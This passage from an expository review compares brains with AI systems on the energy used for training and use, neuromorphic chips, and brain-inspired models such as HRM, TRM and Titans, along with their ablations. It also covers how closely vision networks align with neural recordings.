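Counting evolution as part of a person's training makes the comparison very different. Ajeya Cotra, who used Carlsmith's estimates to forecast AI progress, put the computation of all nervous systems in evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. But because of the genomic bottleneck, a child inherits very little of what those animals learned, so this total greatly overstates a person's training.

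### Energy for learning

A brain that uses 20 watts for 30 years, or about 263,000 hours, consumes 5.3 megawatt-hours. Zador and colleagues estimate that training a leading language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to run about 9,500 brains for 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, enough for about 59,000.

Epoch AI multiplied 246 million hours of H100 use by the chip's maximum power of 700 watts, then by 2.03 for other server equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. It took three quarters of the result because chips rarely run at full power. The total is uncertain because the number of chip-hours is based largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

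This comparison counts the data centre's cooling but not the body that keeps a brain alive. The United States uses about 81 megawatt-hours of energy per person per year, including fuel for transport, heating and industry, or about 2.4 gigawatt-hours over 30 years. Training Grok 4 therefore used as much energy as about 130 Americans use by the age of 30. The larger, brain-only ratio is the relevant one for an engineer who wants to know how little energy learning can take, while this smaller ratio is closer to the energy society uses to educate a person.

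Grok 4 may have needed more operations than a brain to learn, used more energy per operation, or both. Researchers can't yet tell how much each factor contributes to the 59,000-fold energy gap because the brain's FLOP/s is uncertain.

| Brain's computation (FLOP/s) | Grok 4's operations, as a multiple of a 30-year-old brain's | Energy per operation, as a multiple of the brain's |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 50,000 | 1.2 |
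| 10¹⁵ | 500 | 120 |
| 10¹⁷ | 5 | 12,000 |

If the true figure is 10¹³, the chips that trained Grok 4 were almost as efficient as neurons. The brain's advantage would lie in how it learns, and engineers would gain little by copying its cells. If the true figure is 10¹⁷, Grok 4 needed only five times as many operations as a brain, and the brain's hardware would be the part worth copying. Carlsmith's uncertainty therefore matters for deciding which parts of the brain to copy, as well as for forecasting when computers will match it.

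### Energy for use

A trained model uses little energy to answer a question. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy for developing the model. A brain uses that much in a little under two minutes. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a lower figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query (quoted in Willison 2025), which a brain uses in about one minute. So if a person would need ten minutes to write an equally good answer, the chatbot uses less energy than the person's brain, and much less than the person's whole body.

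AI's energy advantage over the brain is less certain for agents, which read long inputs, compute for longer and write longer outputs. The brain uses 160 watt-hours during an eight-hour task, about as much as 270 short chatbot replies. An agent that repeatedly goes through a large collection of files could easily use more than that.

A model's training energy can also be divided among everyone who uses it. If 59,000 people shared Grok 4's training energy, each person's share would equal what a brain uses in 30 years. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. Among that many people, Grok 4's 310 gigawatt-hours would be 310 watt-hours each, which a brain uses in about 16 hours. Even if research and failed experiments used another ten times as much energy, each share would be about what a brain uses in a week.

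People can't share a trained brain in this way, so they need efficient learning more than a company with a billion users does. The case for copying the brain's efficiency is stronger for systems that must keep learning separately in each place they work.

### Chips that work more like brains

Neuromorphic chips save energy partly by copying the way a synapse in the brain stores its own strength. They keep each connection's weight beside the circuit that uses it. In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford estimated that fetching a number from an ordinary computer's main memory took more than 100 times as much energy as multiplying it.

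The other is event-driven processing, in which units wait for spikes, as they do on Loihi 2. Oliver Rhodes, who works on such systems in Manchester, explains in Scallan (2026), *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, that his group puts processors to sleep when no spikes are coming in.

A common type of spiking unit keeps a running total of its input that shrinks over time. Suppose the total shrinks by a tenth at each step, the unit fires when the total reaches 1, and an input of 0.4 arrives at every step. The total goes from 0.4 to 0.76 and then to 1.08, so the unit fires on the third step and starts again from zero. If 1,000 units feed into another unit and only 20 of them spike, the chip does 20 additions, while an ordinary chip would do 1,000 multiplications and 1,000 additions.

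The savings can disappear if spikes have to carry exact numbers. A single spike can signal only yes or no, so sending the value 0.37 to two decimal places by rate alone takes about 100 steps and 37 spikes. The receiving unit then does 37 additions instead of one multiplication. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers who convert a trained network into spikes have to accept longer delays to get accurate results. Others train spiking networks directly. Backpropagation needs gradual changes, so they replace the spike's sudden jump with a smooth approximation during training.

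SpikeGPT, the first language model to use spikes throughout, had versions with 46 million and 216 million parameters. Its developers reported about five times lower energy use on neuromorphic hardware. More recent experiments show that such results depend heavily on the chip.

*SymbolicLight V1* (2026) compares a spiking model of 194 million parameters with a version of GPT-2 of about the same size, both on an Nvidia graphics chip from 2018. The spiking model ran at 23 tokens a second against 92 for GPT-2, and used about 2.8 joules per token against 0.9. The energy figures are rough, because they rely on a single power reading taken after each run. The spiking model used more energy mainly because it was slower. Graphics chips are built for big blocks of multiplications and are poorly suited to updating the spiking model's thousands of leaking totals step by step.

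The result reversed when the model's successor ran on a different chip. *SymbolicLight V2* (2026) reports tests of the same trained model on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange, and on Nvidia's RTX 5090. When the model continued a 32-token prompt by 128 tokens, the FPGA used 0.044 joules per token and the RTX 5090 used 0.403, about nine times as much. The FPGA was also 1.6 times faster.

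This comparison is less favourable to spikes than it looks. The FPGA used integer arithmetic, while the Nvidia chip used 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which takes more energy. The Nvidia chip also ran at its fastest setting rather than its most energy-efficient one, and the researchers hadn't calibrated the two chips' power sensors against each other. Because both chips ran the same model, the ratio measures the effect of the hardware and the type of arithmetic, not whether a spiking model is better than an ordinary transformer.

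*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a model of 370 million parameters that uses sparse activity to generate text with only about a fifth of the usual multiplications. The researchers ran a version without this sparsity on 24 of Intel's Loihi chips and estimated from those measurements that sparsity would cut energy and delay per token by a factor of 3.5 when the model reads a prompt and 5.4 when it writes. They didn't run the sparse model itself on the chips. It does about as well on language tasks as ordinary transformers of 400 to 500 million parameters, so sparsity doesn't seem to make its output much worse.

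*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a language model on several Loihi 2 chips used up to ten times less energy than graphics chips made for small devices, and ran up to four times faster. The model's units passed 16-bit numbers, which carry much more information than spikes. Its weights were all −1, 0 or 1, so the chips could replace multiplications with additions. Such weights also work on ordinary chips, so the spiking hardware may not account for all of the gains.

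The clearest success is in vision. According to the same paper, Speck, a chip that senses changes in a scene and processes them as spikes, draws 0.42 milliwatts when idle and between 0.7 and 15 milliwatts on typical tasks. Even at 15 milliwatts, a 15 watt-hour phone battery could run it for 1,000 hours. Event-driven chips work well in cameras that watch a mostly still scene because there are few events to process.

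Language models are a worse fit for neuromorphic chips, mostly because of their size. *SpikeToken* (2026) notes that each parameter needs its own synapse on the chip, and that today's largest systems have too few synapses for modern LLMs. Intel's Hala Point, which combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, has up to 128 billion synapses, about a fifth of what DeepSeek-V3 would need. The sparse model with 370 million parameters is about 1,800 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3, and its energy savings may not carry over to larger models, which are spread across more chips and have to send more signals between them. Researchers also have trouble getting the hardware. *SpikeToken*, which presents a system that splits text into tokens using spikes, reports no energy measurements on Loihi 2 for lack of access to the chip.

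### How far to follow the brain

A brain learns language, reasoning and much else on about 5 megawatt-hours, so today's training runs are far from the physical limit on efficient learning. Brains aren't at that limit either. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Simon Laughlin and colleagues that neurons and synapses use between 100,000 and 100 million times the minimum energy physically required. The best silicon design could therefore be more efficient than a brain and very different from one.

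Engineers are also making ordinary chips more efficient without copying neurons. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that chip efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year, a rate that would close a 120-fold gap in energy per operation in about 14 years. Better algorithms help too, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of using a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. But total energy use is still rising, because developers use the savings to train bigger models.

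Zador and colleagues set a much more ambitious long-term goal of building a machine that performs like one of today's large computing clusters on less than a kilowatt. The largest known data centre has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips, or roughly 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Doing that much arithmetic on one kilowatt would take about 30,000 times less energy per operation than a brain uses at Carlsmith's central estimate, so even a perfect copy of the brain's hardware wouldn't be enough. The goal makes sense only if the machine can do the same job with far fewer operations, which depends mostly on better algorithms.

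Neuromorphic researchers could make a much stronger case with a fair test on models large enough to be useful. The test would compare a spiking model and an ordinary model with equal accuracy and several billion parameters each, running on the chips that suit them best. Both would use low-precision arithmetic, and the ordinary chip would handle many users' requests at once, as data centres do to save energy. If the spiking model still used several times less energy, that would be good evidence for copying spikes. Running the ordinary model on the neuromorphic chip as well would show how much of the saving came from keeping memory beside computation, which engineers can do without spikes.

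## Experiments that add brain-inspired parts to models

The most direct way to find out whether an idea from the brain helps is to build it into a model and compare that model with one that lacks it. The comparison is fair only if the two models match in other respects, including training data, number of parameters and computation. Matching one of these doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a network that passes its input through the same layers four times has the same number of parameters as one that does so once, but it does four times as much computation.

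A new design tends to change several things at once, so researchers need an ablation that removes only the brain-inspired part. They also need to tune the new model and the comparison model equally hard. Every network has settings that people choose by trial and error, such as how far to move the weights at each training step, and inventors tend to spend longer tuning their own design.

Tuning alone can change which design performs better. Han (2026), in *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, compared an ordinary transformer with a brain-inspired language model that has a fast part and a slow part. Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters. Han measured prediction error as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With the same settings for both, the transformer had the lower error, 4.70 against 4.90. When Han tried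 eight combinations of settings for each design and kept the best, the brain-inspired model had the lower error, 4.31 against 4.54. Han notes that the second result comes from a single run.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

The design of convolutional networks assumes that useful features are local and that the same detectors work everywhere in an image. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested how well a network could recognise images without either assumption. Their vision transformer splits a 224-by-224-pixel image into 196 squares and treats each square like a token of text. Any square can influence any other from the first layer, and the network has to learn from the data which squares are neighbours.

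"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" compared vision transformers with convolutional networks after training them on collections of about 1.3 million, 14 million and 300 million images. Large transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks on the smallest collection, roughly as well on the middle one, and better on the largest. The best transformer then labelled 88.6% of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, against 87.5% for the best comparable convolutional network. It also needed about a quarter as much computation to train.

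A convolutional network trained on pictures with cats' ears only in the top left can still recognise an ear anywhere, because it applies the same detector everywhere. A transformer may need examples of ears in many other places. A million pictures may not include those examples, so the built-in assumption helps. It adds little with 300 million pictures, which cover nearly every position. It also has a drawback, since with small detectors the network can't connect a bicycle's front wheel with its back wheel until several layers in. The trained transformers had learned which squares of the picture were close together, and some of their attention covered nearby squares while some covered the whole picture. They had learned much of what convolution builds in but could also depart from it, roughly as the bitter lesson would predict.

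Later work narrowed the difference with both small and large datasets. Within months, a team at Facebook trained a vision transformer on only the 1.3 million images, heavily cropping, mixing and recolouring them. It reached about 82% on ImageNet, where Dosovitskiy's team had got about 78% from a network of the same size. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and matched vision transformers that had used similar amounts of computation. With plenty of data, the built-in structure stops being an advantage, but it doesn't seem to become much of a handicap.

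### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore, released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small network for solving puzzles. Its design, described in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), is based on three features of the brain. Higher areas of the cortex combine information over longer periods than sensory areas do. Brain rhythms from 4 to 100 cycles a second suggest that different levels work at different speeds. Signals also travel back from later areas to earlier ones, which lets the brain refine its first impression.

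HRM has two transformer modules of the same size. In each round, the fast module runs twice, then the slow module updates once using the fast module's output, and this cycle happens twice. The model then reads a draft answer from the slow module and either stops or continues from its current state for another round, up to 16 rounds in all. During training, it is corrected after every round. Each module has four layers and each round has six module runs, so the longest computation passes through 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers, although the model has only 27 million parameters.

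Training such a long computation by ordinary backpropagation would require storing every step. Wang and colleagues instead sent the correction back through only the last run of each module. They argued that this was also closer to biology, because a brain is unlikely to replay all its past activity each time it learns.

HRM solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on 1,000 puzzles, and found the shortest path in 74.5% of large mazes. Language models of the time that reasoned in words solved none of the Sudokus or mazes. On the first version of the ARC-AGI grid puzzles, HRM scored 40.3%, compared with 34.5% for OpenAI's o3-mini. According to the abstract, HRM is nearly perfect at Sudoku after training on 1,000 examples, but the near-perfect result came from a version trained on 3.8 million puzzles.

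An ordinary transformer of the same size as HRM scored 21% on ARC-AGI and solved no Sudokus or mazes. Wang and colleagues' comparison doesn't isolate the effect of HRM's two modules, because they also let HRM work in repeated rounds. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* separated the effects of these changes.

ARC Prize ran HRM on hidden puzzles, where it scored 32%, an impressive result for such a small model. It then replaced HRM's two modules with one transformer of the same size and kept everything else, including the rounds. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM. HRM does more computation with the same number of parameters, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

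The rounds in which the model revises its own drafts made a far bigger difference. Training with two rounds instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and training with eight doubled it. A model trained with 16 rounds but given only one at test time still beat a model trained with one round by more than 15 points. So the rounds help mainly because the model learns more when it practises improving its drafts.

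Wang and colleagues also had a biological reason for the rounds and compared the repeated corrections with brain rhythms that control when learning happens. But engineers already had the method. ARC Prize points out that the 2018 Universal Transformer also refines its answer in a loop and decides when to stop.

HRM's score also depends on an unusual training method. When the model solves a puzzle, it gets a code number in place of the puzzle's worked examples. It has to learn during training which rule belongs to each number, so it can't attempt a puzzle that was missing from its training. When ARC Prize trained it only on the example pairs of the 400 test puzzles, it still scored 31%, against 41% with the full training set. Most of the score therefore comes from training on the test puzzles' own examples, and little from general skill at finding rules.

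### Smaller and simpler versions

In October 2025, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal removed most of the brain-inspired design. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) observes that the slow module's state is the current draft answer and the fast module's state is a set of working notes. The paper's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps the draft and the notes but updates both with a single two-layer network. The network updates the notes six times, each time using the puzzle, the draft and the old notes, and then updates the draft once from the notes.

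| Test | Ordinary transformer, 27 million parameters | HRM, 27 million | TRM, 5–7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudokus | 0% | 55.0% | 87.4% |
| Large mazes | 0% | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 21.0% | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 0% | 5.0% | 7.8% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau then changed one part of TRM at a time and measured the accuracy on Sudoku.

| Version of TRM | Hard Sudokus solved |
|---|---|
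| Full model | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for notes and draft, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer updates of the notes | 79.5% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| HRM's shortened backpropagation | 56.5% |

The shortened backpropagation, which Wang and colleagues had defended as closer to biology, hurt performance by far the most. Using separate modules hurt it slightly. But cutting the model to one state also hurt performance, so it still seemed possible that the model needed a slow state and a fast one.

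Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, tested this in November 2026 with a model that has one state whose 512 numbers change at different speeds. At each step, every number moves part of the way towards the network's latest output:

new value = (1 − a) × old value + a × latest output

The fastest number has a = 1, so it keeps only the latest output. The slowest has a = 1/49, so after 30 more steps an output still has (48/49)³⁰, or about 54%, of its original weight. The model reads its answer only from the slower half of the numbers, so a change in the outputs must last for a while before it can change the answer.

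This model solved 91.2% of the hard Sudokus at the end of training. Giving all the numbers the same speed lowered this to 81.9%, and removing the averaging lowered it to 55.0%. The gain from using a range of speeds is the best evidence in the work on HRM that an idea from the brain helped, though recurrent networks with several speeds have been around for decades and the moving averages look nothing like two cooperating brain regions. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) also found that models with one state did about as well as HRM.

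Glass and colleagues took unusual care over their control, TRM, tuning it as thoroughly as their own model. They found that two TRM runs, identical except for their random starting point, scored 70.0% and 84.6% on Sudoku. They also found a mistake in TRM's maze training data. Many mazes have several equally short paths, and the rotated copies used for training broke ties differently from the test. Correcting this and revising the training recipe raised TRM's best maze score from 85.3% to 94.5%, level with the new model. That improvement was nearly as large as the gap the original papers reported between HRM and TRM.

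Small networks do well on puzzles like these because there are so few examples. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that adding layers made TRM worse, since a bigger network memorises 1,000 puzzles instead of learning how to solve them. Reusing the same weights many times lets a network compute for longer without giving it more capacity to memorise. The approach is still far behind general-purpose models on ARC-AGI-2, where the new model scored 8.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored more than 90%.

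### Catastrophic forgetting and the hippocampus

A network often loses old skills when it continues training on new material, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A network with two weights shows why. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at zero. In task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 1, so training raises both weights to 0.5. In task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 0, so training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The network now gets task B right, but its answer to task A has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

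The problem comes from learning the tasks one after the other. The network could solve both with weights of 0 and 1, and training converges to those weights if it keeps switching between the tasks, because each extra round halves the remaining error on task A.

The theory of complementary learning systems pairs a fast-learning hippocampus with a slow-learning cortex, an idea DeepMind cited for experience replay. Zador and colleagues add that the hippocampus stores similar episodes in very different sets of cells, which keeps the episodes from interfering with each other. Replaying these episodes to the cortex during sleep works much like switching between tasks A and B.

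Engineers have tested replay against another idea from neuroscience. In 2017 DeepMind published elastic weight consolidation, which it based on evidence that some synapses become harder to change after learning. The method adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

penalty = (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task, Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depended on it, and λ sets how strongly the method protects old skills. In 2019 Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias compared methods on handwritten digits, which a network learned two at a time before having to tell all ten apart. An unprotected network scored about 20%, because it recognised only the last pair. Elastic weight consolidation also scored about 20%. Methods that trained the main network on imitations of the earlier digits, produced by a second network, scored above 90%.

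That result supports replay, but a developer who still has the old data can mix it into the new training without copying the hippocampus. Replay from a separate memory is more useful when the data can't be stored, for example because hospitals must delete patients' records. The test also used small pictures of digits, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would protect the knowledge in a large language model.

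### Memory systems for language models

Most memory systems for language models do not change the model's weights. In 2024 Bernal Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues at Ohio State University and Stanford introduced HippoRAG, which helps a model search a collection of documents. They modelled it on the theory that the hippocampus keeps an index of memories whose content is stored in the cortex.

Suppose one document says that Lena Moor designed the Varna bridge and another says that Lena Moor studied in Oslo. Someone asks where the designer of the Varna bridge studied. An ordinary search finds the first document but may miss the second, which never mentions a bridge. HippoRAG uses a language model to extract short facts from every document and link them in a network of names. To answer the question, it starts at "Varna bridge" and runs a version of PageRank, the algorithm Google first used to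 rank web pages. This passes importance along the links to Lena Moor and on to Oslo, so both documents rank highly.

On one set of questions that need several documents, HippoRAG's top five results contained 89% of the necessary passages, compared with 68% for a strong ordinary search method. It led 52% to 49% on a second set and trailed 78% to 79% on a third. In 2025 the same group reported that HippoRAG and similar systems did worse on simple factual questions than ordinary search with a newer, larger model for comparing texts. Their second version of HippoRAG beat this search by about 7% on questions that link several facts.

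HippoRAG stores the links separately from the text, a choice motivated by the hippocampus. Its gains came from the language model that extracted the facts and from PageRank, which did not come from neuroscience. By Zador and colleagues' standard, HippoRAG is also still a workaround, because it fetches documents without changing the knowledge stored in the model.

Titans, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google introduced at the turn of 2025, does change some of its weights while it reads. Beside an ordinary attention mechanism, it has a small network that serves as long-term memory. After each piece of text, two steps update this memory:

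change = η × previous change − θ × gradient of the recall error

memory = (1 − α) × old memory + change

The gradient is large when the memory predicts the new text badly. Behrouz and colleagues call this surprise, by analogy with people's tendency to remember unexpected events. The first term lets a surprising passage affect what the model stores from the text just after it, and α controls how quickly old content fades.

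In the Titans ablation, every part helped, and removing the fading of old memories hurt performance most. The surprise signal is the gradient that neural networks learn from, the term that carries over past surprise is momentum, which engineers have used in training since the 1960s, and the fading is weight decay. Psychology may have suggested combining them, but the ablation can't show that. The models had at most 760 million parameters. When Gavriel Di Nepi and colleagues rebuilt Titans in 2025, they found that its memory consistently improved on attention alone, though the full system didn't always beat established methods.

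The Google group's next proposal, Nested Learning, lets parts of a model learn at different speeds, so that some weights change with almost every input and others rarely. This is closer to the theory that the hippocampus learns quickly and the cortex slowly. The group tested it in models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer, so its value for large models is still uncertain. In all these memory systems, designers used neuroscience mostly to decide which parts to include, and built those parts with standard machine learning.

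### Two-speed language models

Sapient Intelligence applied HRM's design to language in May 2026. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-billion-parameter model trained in 46 hours on 16 chips for about $1,500. For each token, the fast module runs three times and the slow module once, and then both repeat the sequence. The model scored 84.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and was competitive with open models of two to seven billion parameters that used 96 to 432 times as much computation.

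The model also learned in an unusual way. It trained only on questions paired with answers and only had to predict the answers. It could also read each question in both directions, as gap-filling models do. Wang and colleagues added these changes one at a time to an ordinary transformer and to the two-speed model, keeping the training computation equal. The average scores over their eight tests are:

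| Training method | Ordinary transformer | Two-speed model |
|---|---|---|
| Predict all the text | 41.9% | 51.5% |
| Predict only the answers | 57.6% | 62.3% |
| Predict only the answers and read questions in both directions | 65.3% | 73.4% |

The full recipe scored 31.5 points higher than the baseline. Changing the training method alone raised the transformer's score by 23.4 points. The brain-inspired two-speed design added the other 8.1, a worthwhile gain but about a quarter of the total.

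A transformer with three times as many parameters, which also served as a control for computation, scored 77.0% on DROP, a test that combines reading with simple arithmetic. The two-speed model scored 82.2%, and a model that looped through its layers at a single speed scored 76.2%. The gap between the two-speed and single-speed models is some evidence that the separate speeds help, as long as Wang and colleagues tuned the rival designs as carefully as their own.

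Using one network for both speeds was clearly better for Sudoku, but it seems to be no better for language. At 600 million parameters, a TRM-style model with one shared network scored about the same as the two-module version but needed twice the computation. At one billion parameters, with fewer loops to keep the computation equal, its training became unstable.

The comparison with much larger models is less reliable than the ablation. *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of HRM-Text's training data consists of multiple-choice tasks, which resemble many of the tests. HRM-Text scored zero on HumanEval, a test of writing code. Its training data also includes larger models' solutions to problems, and the figure of 96 to 432 times leaves out the computation that went into those models.

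Mimir, from a Danish group, uses the same architecture with 1.78 billion parameters and was trained on much broader data. Its second version averaged 77.8% on seven English tests, up from 69.0% for the first version and slightly above the 77.1% of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with nine billion parameters. Further training, mostly on a larger and cleaner collection of text, produced the 8.8-point gain, which is about as much as the two-speed architecture added in HRM-Text. Mimir's main comparisons are with other groups' models, which learned from different data, so they can't show how much the architecture contributed.

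After training, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues also varied how many times each module ran. The model still performed fairly well with more or fewer runs of the fast module, but it failed when they changed the number of runs of the slow module. The two modules had therefore learned different functions, although that doesn't show that a model without this division would do worse.

Han's experiment is weaker evidence for the division than it first appears. A model that looped at a single speed stayed at a prediction error of about 7.6 in all five runs, while the two-speed model reached 4.18. A model that knows only how common each token is would have an error of roughly 7.6, so the single-speed model had hardly learned anything. Wang and colleagues trained a single-speed model that learned well, which suggests that Han's failed because its training was unstable, not because it lacked a hierarchy.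 Han's other models were also far from fully trained, since the largest GPT-2, of similar size, reaches an error of about 2.5 on similar text.

All of these models are much smaller than the leading ones. DeepSeek-V3 has nearly 400 times as many parameters as Mimir. Wang and colleagues tested the two-speed design only up to one billion parameters and left larger sizes for later work. Looping also makes a model slower to use. HRM-Text does about four times as much computation per token as an ordinary transformer of its size, and Han measured generation times two to five times as long. A laboratory that trains one small model may accept this, but it would raise the cost of every answer for a company with a billion users.

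### Where the gains appear

The largest gains came when training data was scarce, as with 1,000 Sudokus, a million photographs, or a few tens of billions of tokens of text. A good assumption from physics or linguistics would also help most in these conditions. Of these three cases, researchers have compared models across small and very large datasets only in vision, where the advantage disappeared on the very large ones. Nobody has yet shown whether two-speed language models will also lose their advantage with more data.

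In the ablations, the more literal borrowings from biology helped little or did harm. HRM's two modules added little on ARC-AGI and slightly hurt TRM on Sudoku, HRM's learning shortcut hurt performance badly, and making important weights harder to change failed on the digit tasks. Looser principles did better, such as mixing old experience with new and keeping some information for longer than the rest. In Marr's terms, these are ideas about the algorithm, and engineers implemented them in ways that no brain does.

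Published results probably make brain-inspired parts look better than they are. Suppose 40 teams each add a useless idea to a model and compare one run of it with one run of the original. If scores vary between identical runs with a standard deviation of three points, about five of the teams will see a gain of five points or more by chance. Those five are more likely to publish than the other 35. The real variation may be larger than three points, since the two runs of TRM ended almost 15 points apart.

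Bias can also favour papers that show a fashionable design to be unnecessary, because they attract attention too. ARC Prize and Jolicoeur-Martineau both benefited from HRM's fame. Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper is unusual in listing the ideas that failed, including replacing part of the network with specialised sub-networks and looping until the state stopped changing.

Open contests give a more balanced record because the organisers include the entries that did badly. In the BabyLM Challenge, for example, teams that started training on simple sentences got poor results, which most of them would otherwise have had little reason to publish.

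## Do models that resemble the brain perform better?

Adding a brain-inspired part to a model tests one idea at a time. Researchers can also compare finished models of any design to see whether those with the highest brain alignment perform best. Brain alignment is how well a model's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity for the same input. If alignment made models better, engineers could aim for it directly, without a theory of how the brain works. But alignment and performance could also rise together because both come from training on similar pictures or text, in which case increasing a model's alignment would not improve its performance.

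### Measuring the match

Much of this research concerns vision. Monkeys look at pictures while electrodes record from cells in the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas that brains use to recognise objects. The chain starts in the primary visual cortex, V1, and ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where many cells respond to faces or whole objects. Researchers put the same pictures through a network and fit a linear map, which predicts each neuron's response from the activity x of the network's units:

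predicted response = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A layer can have more units than there are pictures, so some set of weights will nearly always fit the recordings, noise included. Researchers guard against this by testing the map on pictures left out of the fitting. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) fit each map on 90% of the pictures, predict the responses to the other 10%, and repeat this ten times. Their IT data cover 2,560 pictures and 168 electrodes.

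The raw score is the correlation between predicted and recorded responses. But a neuron responds a little differently each time the monkey sees the same picture, so even a perfect model could not predict every response. Researchers therefore divide the raw score by the noise ceiling, the best correlation this variation allows. If a model's raw correlation is 0.40 and the ceiling is 0.80, the model scores 0.50. Brain-Score, an online leaderboard that Martin Schrimpf and colleagues launched in 2018, uses this method for several visual areas. It also tests behaviour by comparing the objects a model mixes up with those primates mix up.

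A linear map can only weight and add, so a good score means that the network already holds the relevant information in an easily readable form, though it may have computed it quite differently from the brain. Even an untrained network can get part of the score. *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) compared a seven-billion-parameter vision transformer with scans of people looking at photographs. The average correlation was 0.03 before training and 0.09 afterwards, so the untrained network already reached a third of the final figure.

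High scores can also come from coincidences in the input. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models trained only on text that predicted activity in brain areas that process speech sounds. Longer written words usually have more sounds, and the models had information about word length. When Toneva's group removed that information from a model, it could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. The group had suspected a problem because neuroscientists already know a lot about the auditory cortex, and Toneva warns that such coincidences would be harder to spot in less familiar areas.

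### Accuracy and alignment in vision

In 2013, a year after AlexNet started the deep learning boom, Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded much like neurons in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex (IT). These networks predicted the neurons' responses better than a network trained directly on the recordings did. As later networks got better at recognising objects, they also got better at predicting IT responses. One analysis found a correlation of 0.92 between the two abilities, although it was weaker among the best networks. Many neuroscientists hoped that engineers would produce ever better models of the brain as a by-product of improving object recognition.

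More accurate networks eventually stopped being better at predicting brain activity. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) tested 135 networks on recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of two monkeys. Among the networks with the best trade-offs between ImageNet accuracy and predicting IT, the more accurate ones predicted IT less well. A small network that labelled 74.3% of pictures correctly predicted the neurons as well as a much larger one that labelled 84.9% correctly. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures but looked at many different points in each one, so the recordings showed which parts of a picture excited the neurons. The neurons responded strongly to faces, to other objects and to things that usually appear near faces, while the best-fitting units in the most accurate networks often responded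 to the background.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same reversal in Brain-Score's data. Networks predicted IT better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where they explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Above that level, more accurate networks tended to predict IT less well. In a separate library of several hundred networks, 111 recognised objects about as well as people and four did better. One of those four, from 2023, matched IT no better than a 2019 network.

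The reason may be that the newest networks use different clues. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the parts of a picture they thought identified the object. Linsley and colleagues compared these highlights with the parts that most influenced each network's answer. The match improved with accuracy at first, then dropped sharply as networks came to rely on background textures and even watermarks. A watermark can help a network identify an animal if most of the training photographs of that animal came from one agency, but it doesn't help a monkey recognize the animal.

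Networks in these comparisons differ in many ways at once, so Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 of their own, varying size, design and the number of training pictures. They summarised the results in two curves, in which C is the training computation in units of 10¹³ FLOP:

alignment with neurons = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16)

alignment with behaviour = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

| Training computation (FLOP) | Alignment with neurons | Alignment with behaviour |
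|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| No limit | 0.48 | 1.00 |

More computation soon stops improving a network's match to neurons, but it keeps making the network's mistakes more like a primate's. The last row makes this behavioural trend look more promising than it is, because a behavioural score of 0.9 would take about 10³² FLOP if the curve holds that far, roughly 100,000 times as much as the largest training runs of 2026. Design mattered mainly when training data was scarce. CORnet, a network with loops like those in the visual cortex, aligned well after little training, but the other designs caught up with enough training images.

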